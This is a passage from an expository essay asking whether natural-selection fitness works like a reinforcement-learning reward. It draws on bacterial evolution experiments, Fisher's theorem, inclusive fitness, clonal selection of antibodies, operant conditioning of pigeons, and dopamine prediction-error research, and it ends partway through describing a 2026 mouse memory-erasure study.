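Useful mutations can also disappear. *Effects of periodic bottlenecks on the dynamics of adaptive evolution* describes how lineages with different beneficial mutations compete when such mutations are common. Because the bacteria in these lineages can't combine their genes, a mutation that speeds up growth by 2% may die out when a rival lineage has one that speeds it up by 5%, much as a good move in chess may get no credit if the game is lost. In sexual species, reshuffling separates genes from their neighbours over the generations, which makes credit assignment more precise.

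Natural selection also gives mutations no credit for what they make possible later. Blount and colleagues explain that growth on citrate depended partly on an earlier mutation, which had improved the cells' use of acetate, a waste product. A learner that estimates values can credit a step that brings no reward yet, as with the robot's charging station, but the earlier mutation had to spread through its effects at the time. Competition probably also delayed growth on citrate. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) links the rise of citrate use to a decline in competition, which gave a weak new ability time to spread and improve.

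### Three strains that beat one another in a circle

Selection can operate without accumulating a total, although fitness in Lenski's flasks has risen for decades as if it were one. In 2002 biologists at Stanford and Yale combined three strains of *E. coli* in an experiment that shows this. One strain produces a colicin, a toxin that kills other *E. coli*, another is sensitive to the toxin, and a third resists it. The producer kills the sensitive strain. The sensitive strain outgrows the resistant one, because resistance alters proteins that cells use to take up nutrients. The resistant strain outgrows the producer, because making the toxin slows the producer's growth.

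In liquid culture, the resistant strain had a fitness of 0.59 relative to the sensitive strain and 1.91 relative to the producer. The producer kills the sensitive strain. If each strain had a single fitness value, the sensitive strain would instead win easily, with a fitness of 1.91/0.59, or about 3.2, relative to the producer.

The researchers grew the three strains together for a week, or about 66 generations. In trials on plates, they copied the pattern of colonies onto a fresh plate each day by pressing both plates against velvet. All three strains survived at high densities on the plates. Producer patches advanced into sensitive patches and resistant patches advanced into producer patches, while the sensitive strain apparently gained ground from the resistant one. In shaken flasks, the producer eliminated the sensitive strain, which could otherwise have beaten the resistant strain. The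 resistant strain then outgrew the producer.

According to the review *Spatial structure*, rare toxin producers do badly in well-mixed surroundings because they share the benefits of killing with cells that make no toxin. *Survival of the weakest in non-transitive asymmetric interactions* describes another circle of three strains, each engineered to make a different colicin. The weakest strain came to dominate, which can happen because the victims it is slow to kill suppress its own enemy.

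A circle can also form over time within a single population. Lenski describes an experiment by Charlotte Paquin and Julian Adams in which later types of yeast displaced earlier ones, but the original type could beat the latest. Fitness declined in the long run even though selection drove every replacement.

Lenski's own experiment seems to be different. Lenski and colleagues found that how well the bacteria competed against their ancestor predicted how well they competed against a much later strain, with a correlation of 0.82. So it makes sense to say that fitness has risen in those flasks. But this is a finding about those bacteria in that environment, and the theory of natural selection does not guarantee it.

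### What Fisher's theorem states

In 1930 the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. Many biologists took it to mean that selection always raises a population's mean fitness, and then found cases in which this was false. Price (1972), in *Fisher’s ‘fundamental theorem’ made clear*, showed that Fisher had proved something narrower. Price, who also devised the Price equation, split the change in mean fitness M into two parts:

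change in M = change due to natural selection + change due to the environment

Fisher's fundamental theorem covers only the part of the change in mean fitness that is due to natural selection. The rate of this part equals the additive genetic variance in fitness, which is the variation one can predict by adding up the average effects of individual alleles. A variance can't be negative, so this part of the change never lowers mean fitness.

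Suppose two strains of bacteria are equally common and grow at rates of 0.3 and 0.1 per hour. The mean is 0.2 and the variance is 0.01, all of it additive because the cells copy themselves whole. The faster strain's share rises at 0.05 per hour, by the replicator equation. Since the strains' growth rates differ by 0.2, selection raises the mean growth rate by 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 per hour each hour, which equals the variance. But if crowding lowers both strains' growth rates by the same amount over the same time, the mean stays at 0.2.

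Fisher's "environment" included climate, crowding, other species and the effects of genes on one another. Price concluded that selection always improves a population's fitness for the conditions that held a moment earlier. Because conditions keep changing, mean fitness is about as likely to fall as to rise.

Contrary to the popular reading, selection does not steadily raise population growth. Kokko points out that if it did, today's sharks would be multiplying far faster than those of the Triassic. Suppose a habitat always holds two million cells, at first half ancestral and half evolved. The evolved type might grow to 1,259,260 while the ancestor falls to 740,740, so the evolved type's numbers change by a factor 1.7 times as large as the ancestor's. Once the ancestor has gone, evolved cells compete only with one another, and on average each one replaces itself. Lenski's evolved populations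 even produce fewer cells than the ancestor when each grows alone, partly because the evolved cells are larger.

### The dispute over maximisation

Many biologists who study behaviour nevertheless assume that organisms act as if they were maximising inclusive genetic fitness. Suppose an animal gives up one offspring so that its sister can raise three more. Under Hamilton's rule, selection can favour this if the sister's extra offspring, multiplied by the relatedness between the sisters, outnumber the offspring given up. Full sisters have a relatedness of one half, so the three extra offspring count as 1.5, which is greater than 1. According to *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, such reasoning has also produced testable predictions about sex ratios, the harmfulness of parasites and signals between parents and offspring.

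Alan Grafen has tried to give this practice a mathematical basis through his Formal Darwinism project, which links changes in gene frequency to optimisation. In *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, Levin and Grafen (2019) defend the "as if" view on practical grounds. They accept that other quantities, such as offspring number, predict gene frequencies correctly in a wider range of models, but argue that research on social behaviour would be more or less impossible without inclusive fitness.

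In *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch separates four claims about fitness maximization that are easy to confuse. Each concerns either the average fitness of a population or the behaviour of individuals, and describes either the equilibrium that selection reaches or the direction of change. None implies another. For example, where malaria is common, people with one copy of the sickle-cell allele survive better than people with two copies or none. In the standard model, the population settles at the mixture of alleles that gives the highest possible mean fitness. Many individuals still have one of the worse genotypes, because parents with one copy each can't pass that combination to all their children.

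Other objections concern how often selection maximises anything. Sarkar argues in *Formal Darwinism* that when fitness depends on how common each type is, selection typically does not maximise mean fitness, and probably not any closely related quantity. *The inclusive fitness controversy* adds that steady improvement depends on a stable environment, weak random effects and suitable genetics. Selection is also limited to the variants that mutation supplies. *Defining fitness in an uncertain world*, a later contribution to Grafen's project, proves a version of Fisher's theorem under quite general conditions but does not show that organisms maximise fitness.

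The two sides are closer than they first appear. Birch recommends looking for maximisation principles that hold under stated conditions, then showing that those conditions held when a particular trait evolved. Levin and Grafen adopt Birch's view that inclusive fitness is useful even without a fully general proof, but they still disagree with the sceptics about how far to trust it. Researchers also disagree about whether inclusive fitness is the right quantity at all. Lutz Fromhage and colleagues, for instance, argue that it can't explain the sterile workers of termites.

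Even if Grafen were completely right, fitness would still not be a reward. A soap film stretched across a wire loop settles into the shape with the smallest area without receiving any signal about its area. Similarly, organisms could be superbly designed for reproduction without receiving their fitness as a signal.

### Who the learner would be

A reward also needs a learner to receive it, and natural selection has several candidates. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) describes the philosopher David Hull's 1980 distinction between replicators and interactors. A replicator, such as a gene, "passes on its structure directly in replication". An interactor deals with its environment as a cohesive whole, and its success or failure determines which replicators become more common. When faster deer escape predators and leave more young, the deer are interactors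 and their genes are replicators. Hull treated lineages separately, as the things that evolve.

The two-button learner acts and changes as a result, but nothing in Lenski's flasks does both. The cells feed and divide, but their success doesn't alter their genomes. The population changes, but it doesn't act as a whole.

Colicins make this separation especially clear, because a producer cell has to burst to release its toxin. The cell is dead before the toxin takes effect, so it could not use a reward for releasing it. The space the toxin clears goes to other producers, which carry the same genes.

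Richard Dawkins holds that genes are the ultimate beneficiaries of evolution because alleles are what survive. That may be right, but a gene can benefit in this sense without receiving any information. Groups, organisms and genes can all be interactors, and biologists disagree about which ones matter in a given case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Okasha's conclusion that neither of two leading mathematical methods separates the causes correctly in every case. Developmental systems theorists reject Hull's division altogether and treat the whole developing system as the unit that evolves.

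### The best case for calling fitness a reward

The most plausible learner is the population, with its mix of genomes as the policy. A population's standard of success keeps shifting, but this also happens in ordinary reinforcement learning when several agents learn at once, because the reward for an action depends on what the others are doing. If two learners play rock-paper-scissors, one that does well with rock will do badly once its opponent switches to paper. Computer scientists still call the payoffs rewards, even though neither learner's score has to rise over time.

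Fitness similarly must depend on both an individual's own strategy and the incumbent strategy, which the rest of the population follows, as *Extending the range of additivity in using inclusive fitness* explains. An incumbent strategy is stable if no rare mutant can spread better than it does in that population. This is close to an equilibrium in a game, where no player can do better by changing only their own strategy.

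A defender can say that fitness could be a reward even if a population doesn't represent it, since the two-button learner doesn't represent its payoffs either. Cell division changes the mix of genomes, just as reward changes the probability of pressing a button, and under the conditions given in the last section both changes follow the same equation.

This is a good argument for calling fitness a reward in the broadest sense, but a reward signal is separate from the action it evaluates. An engineer could reward the two-button learner for pressing the wrong button, delay the reward or disconnect the signal, and the learner would learn something different from the same presses. Lenski's flasks have no separate signal like this. When a cell divides, its strain gains a cell, and that gain is itself the change in the population. To get a different result, someone would have to change how the cells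 themselves live, die or move between flasks.

Artificial selection comes closer to using a reward. If a researcher measured the growth in every flask and started the next round from the one with the most growth, selection would depend on a number that someone could misreport, and a false number would change how the bacteria evolved. But the researcher would receive that number, not the bacteria.

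## Selection within one lifetime in antibodies and trained animals

Selection also happens inside a single body, and much faster than in Lenski's flasks. An immune system gets better at making antibodies against a virus over a few weeks, and a hungry pigeon can learn in an hour or so to peck a small disc for grain. Both processes start with variation and end with more of what worked. Unlike the bacteria, the pigeon also gets a reward, the grain, that is separate from the peck that earned it.

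### Selection by consequences

In *Selection by consequences* (1984, first published in 1981), Skinner argued that natural selection, operant conditioning and the evolution of cultures all work by the same kind of causation. In operant conditioning, an animal makes a response more or less often depending on what followed that response in the past.

This explains apparent purpose by what happened in the past. On Skinner's account, a pigeon pecks because earlier pecks brought grain, not in order to get more, just as finches have deep beaks because their deep-beaked ancestors survived. Skinner writes in *About Behaviorism* that all three processes "dispense with a prior creative design and a prior purpose" (passage posted by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2017). *Adaptation, Teleology, and Selection by Consequences* defends this position and places selection in a category of its own, neither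 mechanistic nor directed at a goal.

The Price equation holds for anything with an average, but Skinner finds selection by consequences only in living things and the machines they make. A river that sorts pebbles by size does not count. In Skinner's account, natural selection prepares a species for conditions like those its ancestors met, while conditioning lets an individual cope with new ones. A species that learns quickly has less need for inborn habits, so conditioning can partly replace the natural selection of behaviour.

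Even if natural selection, conditioning and cultural evolution share a mode of causation, only conditioning clearly involves a reward. A trained pigeon receives grain, but a bacterium under natural selection receives nothing that measures its success. Skinner says that cultures evolve because of a practice's effect on the group, not because of the rewards to individual members.

The philosopher Terry Smith objected that the comparison rests on empirical assumptions about how animals learn. It could fail if, for example, consequences affect some kinds of behaviour much less than others, or if inborn tendencies settle most of what an animal can learn. In *Selection by Consequences, Causality and Essentialism*, Burgos complains that Skinner's defenders treat conditioning as literally a process of evolution but have never said exactly what mode of causation the two share. Killeen, a sympathetic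 behaviour analyst, accepts in *The non-Darwinian evolution of behavers and behaviors* (2018) that successful organisms and rewarded responses become more common, but argues that other processes play a much larger part in both fields than most readers suppose.

### How antibodies improve

A body can make antibodies against substances that neither it nor its ancestors ever met. In 1940 the chemist Linus Pauling proposed that the foreign substance, or antigen, acts as a template on which an antibody takes shape. That would be learning by instruction, since the antigen would supply the right answer. The theory failed once biologists worked out how cells make proteins, as Darden and Cain (1989) recount in *Selection Type Theories*.

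In 1955 the immunologist Niels Jerne proposed instead that antibodies of every kind exist before the antigen arrives, and that the antigen only picks out those that fit. Jerne thought that an antibody carried into a cell could prompt the cell to make more of the same molecule. Macfarlane Burnet found this unlikely, because nobody knew of a protein that worked in this way, and in 1957 moved the selection from molecules to cells. Burnet's theory, clonal selection, still underlies the standard account:

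1. Developing B cells, the white blood cells that make antibodies, shuffle pieces of their antibody genes at random. Each cell ends up with one kind of antibody, which it carries on its surface. The body removes or silences many of the cells that would attack its own tissues.
2. When a virus arrives, the few cells whose antibodies happen to fit part of it bind to it.
3. Those cells multiply, and some of their descendants release antibodies into the blood.
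4. In other descendants, the antibody genes mutate at roughly a million times the normal rate.
5. Cells whose antibodies now fit better pick up more antigen. They therefore get stronger signals to divide from helper T cells, another kind of white blood cell. Most of the others die, and the survivors go through steps 4 and 5 again.

Suppose 1% of the cells bind well enough to divide three times in each round, while the rest divide once. The better binders multiply eightfold per round and the others twofold, so after four rounds the better binders make up about 72% of the total. Some cells persist for years and allow a faster response if the virus returns.

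Each round copies whole cells, as in Lenski's flasks, and the variation is also blind. The mutations are concentrated in the antibody genes, but they occur regardless of whether they will improve the fit. Credit assignment is more precise than in bacteria, however, because each B cell makes only one kind of antibody. Multiplying a successful cell therefore multiplies the antibody that made it successful and little else.

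The signals from T cells are closer to a reward than anything in the flasks. In 2010 the immunologist Gabriel Victora and colleagues gave some of the B cells in mice extra antigen by a route that bypassed their surface antibodies. Those cells multiplied more than others whose antibodies fitted just as well. A B cell can therefore get more of the signal without having a better antibody, just as a learner can get a reward for pressing the wrong button if an engineer sets it up that way. But the signal changes how many descendants a cell leaves rather than leading the cell to make a better antibody, so the improvement appears only in the population.

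### How a pigeon learns to peck a key

To train a pigeon to peck a key (a small disc that registers pecks), an experimenter puts the hungry bird in a box with the key and a hopper that offers grain for a few seconds at a time. Few pigeons peck the key straight away, so the experimenter first gives grain when the bird turns towards the key, then only when it steps closer, and finally only when its beak touches the disc. Psychologists call this shaping. It relies on variation in the bird's behaviour at every stage. For example, a bird that has learned to stand near the key will sometimes stretch its neck towards it, and the experimenter can then reward the stretch.

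It is much less clear what the process copies. A peck doesn't produce copies of itself, but a lasting change in the bird's nervous system makes further pecks more likely. Dopamine neurons probably play a part in this change.

Baum's *Behavior and the General Evolutionary Process* avoids the difficulty by treating behaviour as a population of responses and requiring recurrence instead of copying. If key pecks make up 20% of a bird's movements on Monday and 60% on Friday, the population of responses has changed much as a population of bacteria changes when one strain spreads. The arithmetic is the same, as it was for the Cross learner, but the causes differ, because a bacterium of strain A produces the next A cells, whereas the bird, not the previous peck, produces the next peck.

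The six questions show how far the two cases differ:

| Question | Antibodies | Pigeon |
|---|---|---|
| What varies? | Antibody genes, with one version in each B cell | The bird's movements |
| What scores it? | How well the antibody binds the antigen | Whether grain follows |
| What receives the score? | The B cell, indirectly, through signals from T cells | The bird |
| How does credit reach the parts that earned it? | Through the multiplication of cells that each make one antibody | Mostly through timing: whatever the bird did just before the grain came gains strength |
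| What persists? | Long-lived B cells | Changes in the nervous system |
| Does anything have the score as its aim? | Nothing in the cells | Possibly the bird, if it expects grain and pecks to get it |

Skinner would have rejected the last answer, since his theory was meant to explain behavior without expectations. But whether a pigeon expects grain is an empirical question, and showing that reward shaped its pecking doesn't answer it.

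### A general account of selection

Darden and Cain tried to describe what all selection theories have in common. In their scheme, individuals that differ in some property share an environment that contains a "critical factor". Because of that property, they interact with the environment differently, which causes some to benefit and others to suffer. Those that benefit may then reproduce more, and longer-term benefits may follow. In their main example, the individuals are peppered moths, the property is dark colour, and the critical factor is soot that has blackened the trees. Birds catch fewer of the dark moths, which then leave more offspring.

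The scheme separates steps that people often treat as one. Toads with longer tongues can catch insects from further away, but if insects are plentiful, every toad eats well and longer tongues aren't selected for. Benefit and reproduction also don't always go together. A breeder who wants grapes with few seeds chooses plants that reproduce poorly on their own, then grows more of them.

Darden and Cain meant their scheme to help scientists develop new theories. A scientist who wants to explain how one thing comes to fit another can fill in the scheme's blanks and test the result. They tried it on the biologist Gerald Edelman's theory of the brain, later known as neural Darwinism. Edelman proposed in 1978 that early development produces many groups of neurons, wired differently but able to respond to the same signal. Experience then strengthens the groups that respond best, so the brain handles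 familiar signals more efficiently.

Edelman had not said which property of a neuron group's wiring made it respond better, or which feature of the signal it responded to. Immunologists, by contrast, could point to the shapes of the antibody and the antigen. Darden and Cain described Edelman's theory as speculative and unfinished, and it has never gained evidence comparable to that for clonal selection. Neuron groups also don't multiply, so Darden and Cain suggested replacing reproduction in the scheme with "reproduction or amplification or reinforcement", which also covers the trained pigeon.

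Some changes that look like adaptation don't fit even this loose description. When certain bacteria meet the sugar lactose, they begin to make enzymes that digest it. Lactose switches on genes the cells already have, so this response, which biologists first called enzyme adaptation, involves no selection among competing variants.

Hull, Langman and Glenn (2001) proposed a stricter test in *A general account of selection*. David Hull, who also applied selection to science, wrote the paper with an immunologist and a behaviour analyst. They worried that an account broad enough to cover biology, immunology and behaviour might become "so general as to be vacuous", so they required replication, variation and interaction with the environment. Replication must alternate with interaction, so that the environment affects which changes are passed on.

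Selection requires testing and copying to alternate. A sieve tests grains but doesn't copy the ones that pass, so it sorts them only once. A cell line that copied itself without being tested would only accumulate random changes. B cells clearly meet the requirement, since they bind, multiply, mutate and bind again. The pigeon meets it only if a change in its nervous system counts as replication, which is in doubt.

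Hull and colleagues accept that the three cases differ in other ways. In evolution, organisms do most of the interacting with the environment. In immunity, the organism only contains the antibodies and antigens that interact. In operant learning, most of the interactions extend into the world outside the organism. Neither an immune response nor a trained habit passes to the animal's offspring.

Commentators criticised the account from both sides. *Natural selection and metaphors of "selection"* (Heschl, 2001) argues that true selection always means the spread or disappearance of living organisms. On this view, trained behaviour and B-cell mutations are both internal rearrangements, not selection. The rule is clear but seems too narrow for antibodies. B cells vary, and they multiply or die according to how well they bind. It is hard to see why living inside a larger organism should matter.

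Another commentary objected that the account of behaviour leaves out stimuli, even though it makes interaction with the environment essential. The account therefore misses classical conditioning, in which an animal learns to respond to a signal that regularly precedes something important. This leaves even its explanation of the pigeon's pecking incomplete. David and Harriet Williams reported in 1969 that pigeons will peck a key that lights up shortly before grain arrives, and that many keep pecking when each peck cancels the grain. Losing the grain should have eliminated the pecking, so the link between the light and the food must be part of the explanation.

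*Further Thoughts on Skinner's Selectionism* suggests that apparent exceptions to the comparison with evolution are cases of directed variation, in which the variants are not random. That may be true of some of them. But if defenders can call variation directed whenever the comparison fails, almost nothing could count against it, which again raises the worry that the comparison is vacuous.

The best argument for a general account is that the alternative can be even vaguer. Simon and Hessen, in *Selection as a Domain-general Evolutionary Process*, point out that the word "learning" explains very little about how behaviour comes about, and want to replace it with specific processes that generate and refine new behaviour. Papale and Doolittle (2024), in *Towards a More General Theory of Evolution by Natural Selection*, build on Hull's ideas to extend Darwinian explanation to more cases.

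### Flies or dark specks

In *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini use the likeness between evolution and conditioning to attack both theories. They accept that species descend from common ancestors, but deny that natural selection explains how species changed. They describe Darwin's theory and Skinner's as each consisting only of a random generator of traits and a filter.

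They list further assumptions that the two theories share. Both attribute change mainly to the environment and very little to an organism's internal structure. Both expect change to be gradual, and neither allows for a temporary setback that makes a larger gain possible later. Only events that have already happened count, so a river that will dry up next week does not affect fitness now, and a change in the reward schedule on Tuesday does not affect Monday's habits. Neither theory appeals to thoughts or intentions.

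Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini ask why everyone still believes Darwin's theory of evolution when few psychologists still believe Skinner's theory of learning. They largely answer this themselves when they write that evolution is mindless but learning is not. Scrooge, for example, can work out that turning down the office heating would save money without ever having been rewarded for doing it. If Skinner's theory fails because animals and people can think ahead, that is no objection to Darwin's theory, because evolution can't think ahead.

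Their main objection is about properties that always occur together. A frog snaps at flies and at other small, dark, moving specks. Suppose every such speck in the ponds where frogs evolved was a fly. Then the frogs that snapped at flies were the same frogs that snapped at specks, and we can't tell from the record of survival and reproduction alone whether selection was for snapping at flies or at specks.

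Evolving Thoughts' *Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini on natural selection* (2010) calls this argument childish if it is all Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini have. The argument does identify a real difference between natural selection and deliberate breeding. Breeders who select animals for better wool or more milk have often got floppy ears and curly tails as well. We know these were by-products because we can ask the breeders what they wanted. Frogs had no breeder, so we can't find out in the same way which of their traits are by-products.

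Many reviewers took the book to deny that there is any fact about which trait causes success. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini rejected that reading in a letter to the *Times Literary Supplement*, quoted by Why Evolution Is True (2010), and elaborated in their replies to critics for the paperback edition. An experimenter can find out whether whisky or ice makes a drinker tipsy by leaving out each in turn, and biologists can test traits the same way. But natural selection can't run experiments. It can only respond to correlations between traits and fitness, which are the same for two traits that always occur together.

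They judge Darwin's theory to be worse than Skinner's. Skinner at least offered laws of association to explain how the filter works, though they consider those laws false. In their view, Darwin's theory is empty because it has no account of the filter at all.

### What causal tests can separate

Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, replies that the distinction they want is an ordinary causal one. Hearts pump blood and also make thumping noises, so any animal with one trait has the other. Both traits became more common, so there was selection *of* both. Selection *for* a trait requires that the trait cause organisms to reproduce more, which pumping did and the noise did not.

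Elliott Sober, a philosopher of biology, illustrates the difference between selecting an object and selecting for a property with a toy that contains balls of several sizes, each size a different colour. When a child shakes the toy, the smallest balls, which are green, fall through the holes in a series of discs to the bottom. The toy selects the green balls, but it selects them for their size, because they would settle in the same places if someone repainted them. The toy needs no mind to select for size in this way.

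The philosophers Ned Block and Philip Kitcher gave a similar answer in a 2010 review. Dark colour caused some moths to survive and reproduce, while traits that merely came along with it did not. They argued that this causal difference is enough to distinguish dark colour from the other traits, so no further mechanism has to pick out the right one.

Biologists can test such claims. Sober suggests stopping a heart from pumping while it still makes noise, then muffling the noise while it pumps. If two genes always occur together in nature, researchers can disable each one separately, then both. The red colonies in Lenski's experiment are a real case of the problem, since redness was not selected for and spread only by hitchhiking.

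Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini object that Sober's definition makes the theory circular. If "selected for" just means "caused reproductive success", then saying that a trait was selected for cannot explain its success. This is correct, but it does little to weaken the theory. Biologists want to explain why a trait is common now, and the fact that it caused its earlier bearers to reproduce more does explain that.

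The two sides also disagree about whether evolution has laws. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini doubt it, because what helps an organism depends so heavily on the species and its surroundings. Sober offers Fisher's model of the sex ratio as a counterexample. If mating is random and sons take as many resources to raise as daughters, an excess of males produces selection for having daughters. This holds for any population that meets the conditions, and it predicts what would happen if the ratio changed. Biologists can explain why dark moths spread without a single law that covers every trait in every species. Such a law might well be hopelessly complicated, as Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini say.

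The frog is a harder case than the heart because flies and specks both help explain why it snaps. Darkness and movement trigger the snap, while the food in the fly helps the frog reproduce. An experimenter can separate the two by offering pellets, which the frog will snap at without getting any nourishment. Under Sober's definition, a trait is an adaptation *for* something if it evolved because it had that effect, so snapping at specks can be an adaptation for eating flies.

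But causal tests cannot detect a difference that never affected success. A second kind of frog might check for wings before it snaps, without using extra time or energy. In a pond where every speck is a fly, the two kinds eat equally well, so under the replicator equation their ratio stays the same and selection favours neither. To find out which kind a frog is, someone has to show it a speck without wings.

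The same is true of training. In an experiment published in 1961, the psychologist George Reynolds gave two pigeons grain for pecking a key showing a white triangle on a red background, but not for pecking one showing a white circle on green. He then presented the shapes and colours separately. One bird pecked at the red key and largely ignored the triangle, and the other did the reverse.

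## Dopamine neurons as a learning signal

When grain makes a pigeon more likely to peck a key, something in its brain must respond to the grain and change the bird's later behavior. Much of the evidence on how this happens involves dopamine, a chemical that certain neurons deep in the brain release into many other regions. In the 1990s neuroscientists found that these neurons fire in a pattern that closely matches the temporal-difference error, a quantity computer scientists had devised for training programs. This match made the brain the most literal case of reinforcement learning outside computers, although researchers now disagree about how far the match holds.

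### The temporal-difference error

A reward prediction error is the difference between the reward that a learner expected and the reward, or new expectation of reward, that came. The temporal-difference error is a version that a learner can calculate at every moment, without waiting to see how everything turns out:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward at this step, V is the learner's estimate of the reward still to come, and γ is the discount on later rewards. The error δ is positive when the outcome or the outlook is better than the learner estimated. The learner then multiplies δ by a fraction called the learning rate and adds the result to V(now).

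Suppose a tone comes on without warning and, after a short silence, a drop of juice worth 10 arrives. For simplicity, there is no discount (γ = 1) and the learning rate is one half. The learner's value estimates all start at 0, and the estimate for the time before the tone stays there.

On the first trial the juice is a complete surprise, so the error is 10, and the value of the silence rises to 5. On the second trial, the estimate jumps from 0 to 5 when the tone ends and the silence begins. This is an error of 5 before any juice has arrived, and it raises the value of the tone to 2.5. The juice is now half expected, so it produces an error of 10 − 5 = 5.

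| Trial | Error when the tone starts | Error when the silence starts | Error at the juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 3.75 | 1.25 |
| After many trials | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Then one without juice | 10 | 0 | −10 |

Over the trials, the error moves from the juice back to the tone, the earliest sign that juice is coming. This helps with credit assignment. In the earlier chess example, when the estimated chance of winning falls from 0.7 to 0.4, the error would be −0.3. A learner can use the same error to change its policy, by making an action more likely when a positive error follows it.

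Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed the method in the 1980s, partly from psychologists' models of animal learning. One finding behind those models is called blocking. If a rat has learned that a light predicts food, and a sound then accompanies the light, the rat learns almost nothing about the sound. The light already predicts the food fully, so there is no error to learn from.

### Recordings from monkeys

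*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) compared the temporal-difference error with recordings from single dopamine neurons in awake monkeys. In one task, a monkey received fruit juice for touching a lever after a small light came on. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and no juice came, their firing fell well below its normal rate at the moment the juice was due. These three patterns match the first row and the last two rows of the table.

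The neurons were also sensitive to timing. When the juice came half a second early or late, they responded to it again. When it was late, their firing also dipped at the time it usually came.

Between 55% and 80% of the neurons showed these responses, which were much the same for juice and for a small piece of apple. The signal therefore seemed to be a single number that reached many parts of the brain at once, like the reward in the REINFORCE rule.

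Schultz and colleagues pointed to older experiments suggesting that the firing of dopamine neurons helps cause learning rather than just accompanying it. Rats will press a bar to stimulate the pathways that contain these neurons, often in preference to food or sex, and animals given drugs that block dopamine learn more slowly to press a bar for food. Stronger evidence came from optogenetics, a technique that makes chosen neurons respond to light. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes a 2013 experiment in which Steinberg and colleagues overcame blocking by stimulating rats' dopamine neurons, so that the rats learned about a cue they would otherwise have ignored. In later experiments, briefly silencing dopamine neurons had the same effect as a disappointing reward.

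The idea was slow to gain acceptance. Montague recalls that an initial study was rejected seven times before it was published in 1996, according to the Cognitive Neuroscience Society. Sutton and Barto had based their method on how animals behave, so it was bound to fit some of that behaviour. They had not designed it to fit the firing of any neuron, so its match with dopamine neurons is more impressive than a match with behaviour alone would be.

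If the theory is right, the six questions have these answers:

| Question | Learning through dopamine |
|---|---|
| What varies? | What the animal does |
| What scores it? | The reward that follows, such as juice |
| What receives the score? | Connections between neurons, through a dopamine signal that compares the reward with what the animal expected |
| How does credit reach the parts that earned it? | The error moves back to earlier events, and connections that were recently active change |
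| What persists? | The strength of the connections |
| Does anything have the score as its aim? | Possibly the animal, but the signal would train it either way |

Unlike Lenski's flasks, the brain has a separate signal, which an experimenter can add, remove or delay while leaving the food alone.

### Learning backwards from the reward

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, proposed that dopamine serves a different kind of learning. The mesolimbic pathway, which runs from the ventral tegmental area in the midbrain to regions including the nucleus accumbens, is where the dopamine signal looks most like a temporal-difference error. Whereas a temporal-difference learner hears a tone and estimates how much juice will follow, a learner in their model, adjusted net contingency for causal relations (ANCCR), gets juice and then works out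 which cues came before it, much as someone with food poisoning thinks back over recent meals.

*Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* explains that the model assigns credit to a cue by comparing how strong an animal's memory of the cue is when a reward arrives with how strong that memory usually is. A tone that sounds all day would get no credit, because the animal's memory of it would be no stronger than usual when the reward arrived.

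The animal still needs a forecast to act on, so the model converts the backward link into a forward one with Bayes' rule:

P(reward follows cue) = P(cue came before reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

Suppose a tone sounds 100 times and juice comes 10 times, always after a tone. A tone preceded every delivery of juice, so the first term is 100%. Multiplying it by 10/100, the ratio of juice deliveries to tones, gives a forecast of a 10% chance of juice after each tone. In this model, dopamine signals that two events are causally related and promotes learning about the cause. Jeong and colleagues argued that the model explained dopamine activity in mice that temporal-difference learning could not.

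Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, tested the two theories against each other. Mice first learned that odour A led to water 75% of the time and that odour B never did. On 40% of trials there was neither odour nor water. The researchers then split the mice into three groups. One group continued as before. In the second, water came without warning on 75% of the formerly empty trials. The third received the same extra water, but always after a new odour, C.

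In both groups with extra water, odour A now came before only half of the rewards. A learner that works backwards from the water should therefore respond less to odour A, about equally in both groups. But mice given the extra water without warning licked less after odour A, while mice given it after odour C licked as much as before. The dopamine response to odour A also fell much more in the group with no warning. The researchers tried about 21,000 combinations of settings for ANCCR, and none reproduced this pattern.

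Temporal-difference learning can explain the result through the value of the time before the odour, which was 0 in the tone-and-juice example. If free juice between tones raised that value to 4, the error at the tone would fall from 10 to 6. In Qian and colleagues' experiment, unannounced water could arrive at any moment, which made waiting more valuable. When an odour always preceded the water, the next water was at least a few seconds away, so its discounted value was lower.

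This explanation depends on how the mice represent the gaps between trials. A model that ignored the gaps predicted no change in either group, and one with perfect timing predicted a fall in both. In the most successful model, the mouse had a growing belief that the next trial was about to start. Qian and colleagues then trained small neural networks to predict reward from the odours and water alone, and the networks developed similar internal states without being designed to. A commentary on the work, *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), concluded that the findings reaffirmed the temporal-difference theory.

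### The reply from experiments on memory erasure

Defenders of ANCCR responded with a different kind of experiment, in which a tone stops bringing food. Animals stop responding to the tone, but they relearn the link very quickly once the food returns, so the original memory must survive in some form. In ANCCR's simple explanation, the animal updates its memory only when a reward arrives, so the memory doesn't change while the tone sounds alone. The animal stops responding because rewards have become rare, but it still remembers that the tone used to come before them. To lose that memory, it would have to get rewards without the tone.

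In *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction in mice. The mice first learned that two tones, A and B, were each followed by sugar water half the time. One group then heard tone A without sugar water until the mice stopped licking. A second group had the same unrewarded A trials, mixed with B trials that still brought sugar water half the time. The researchers next stopped rewarding B as well, and finally went back to rewarding both tones half the time.

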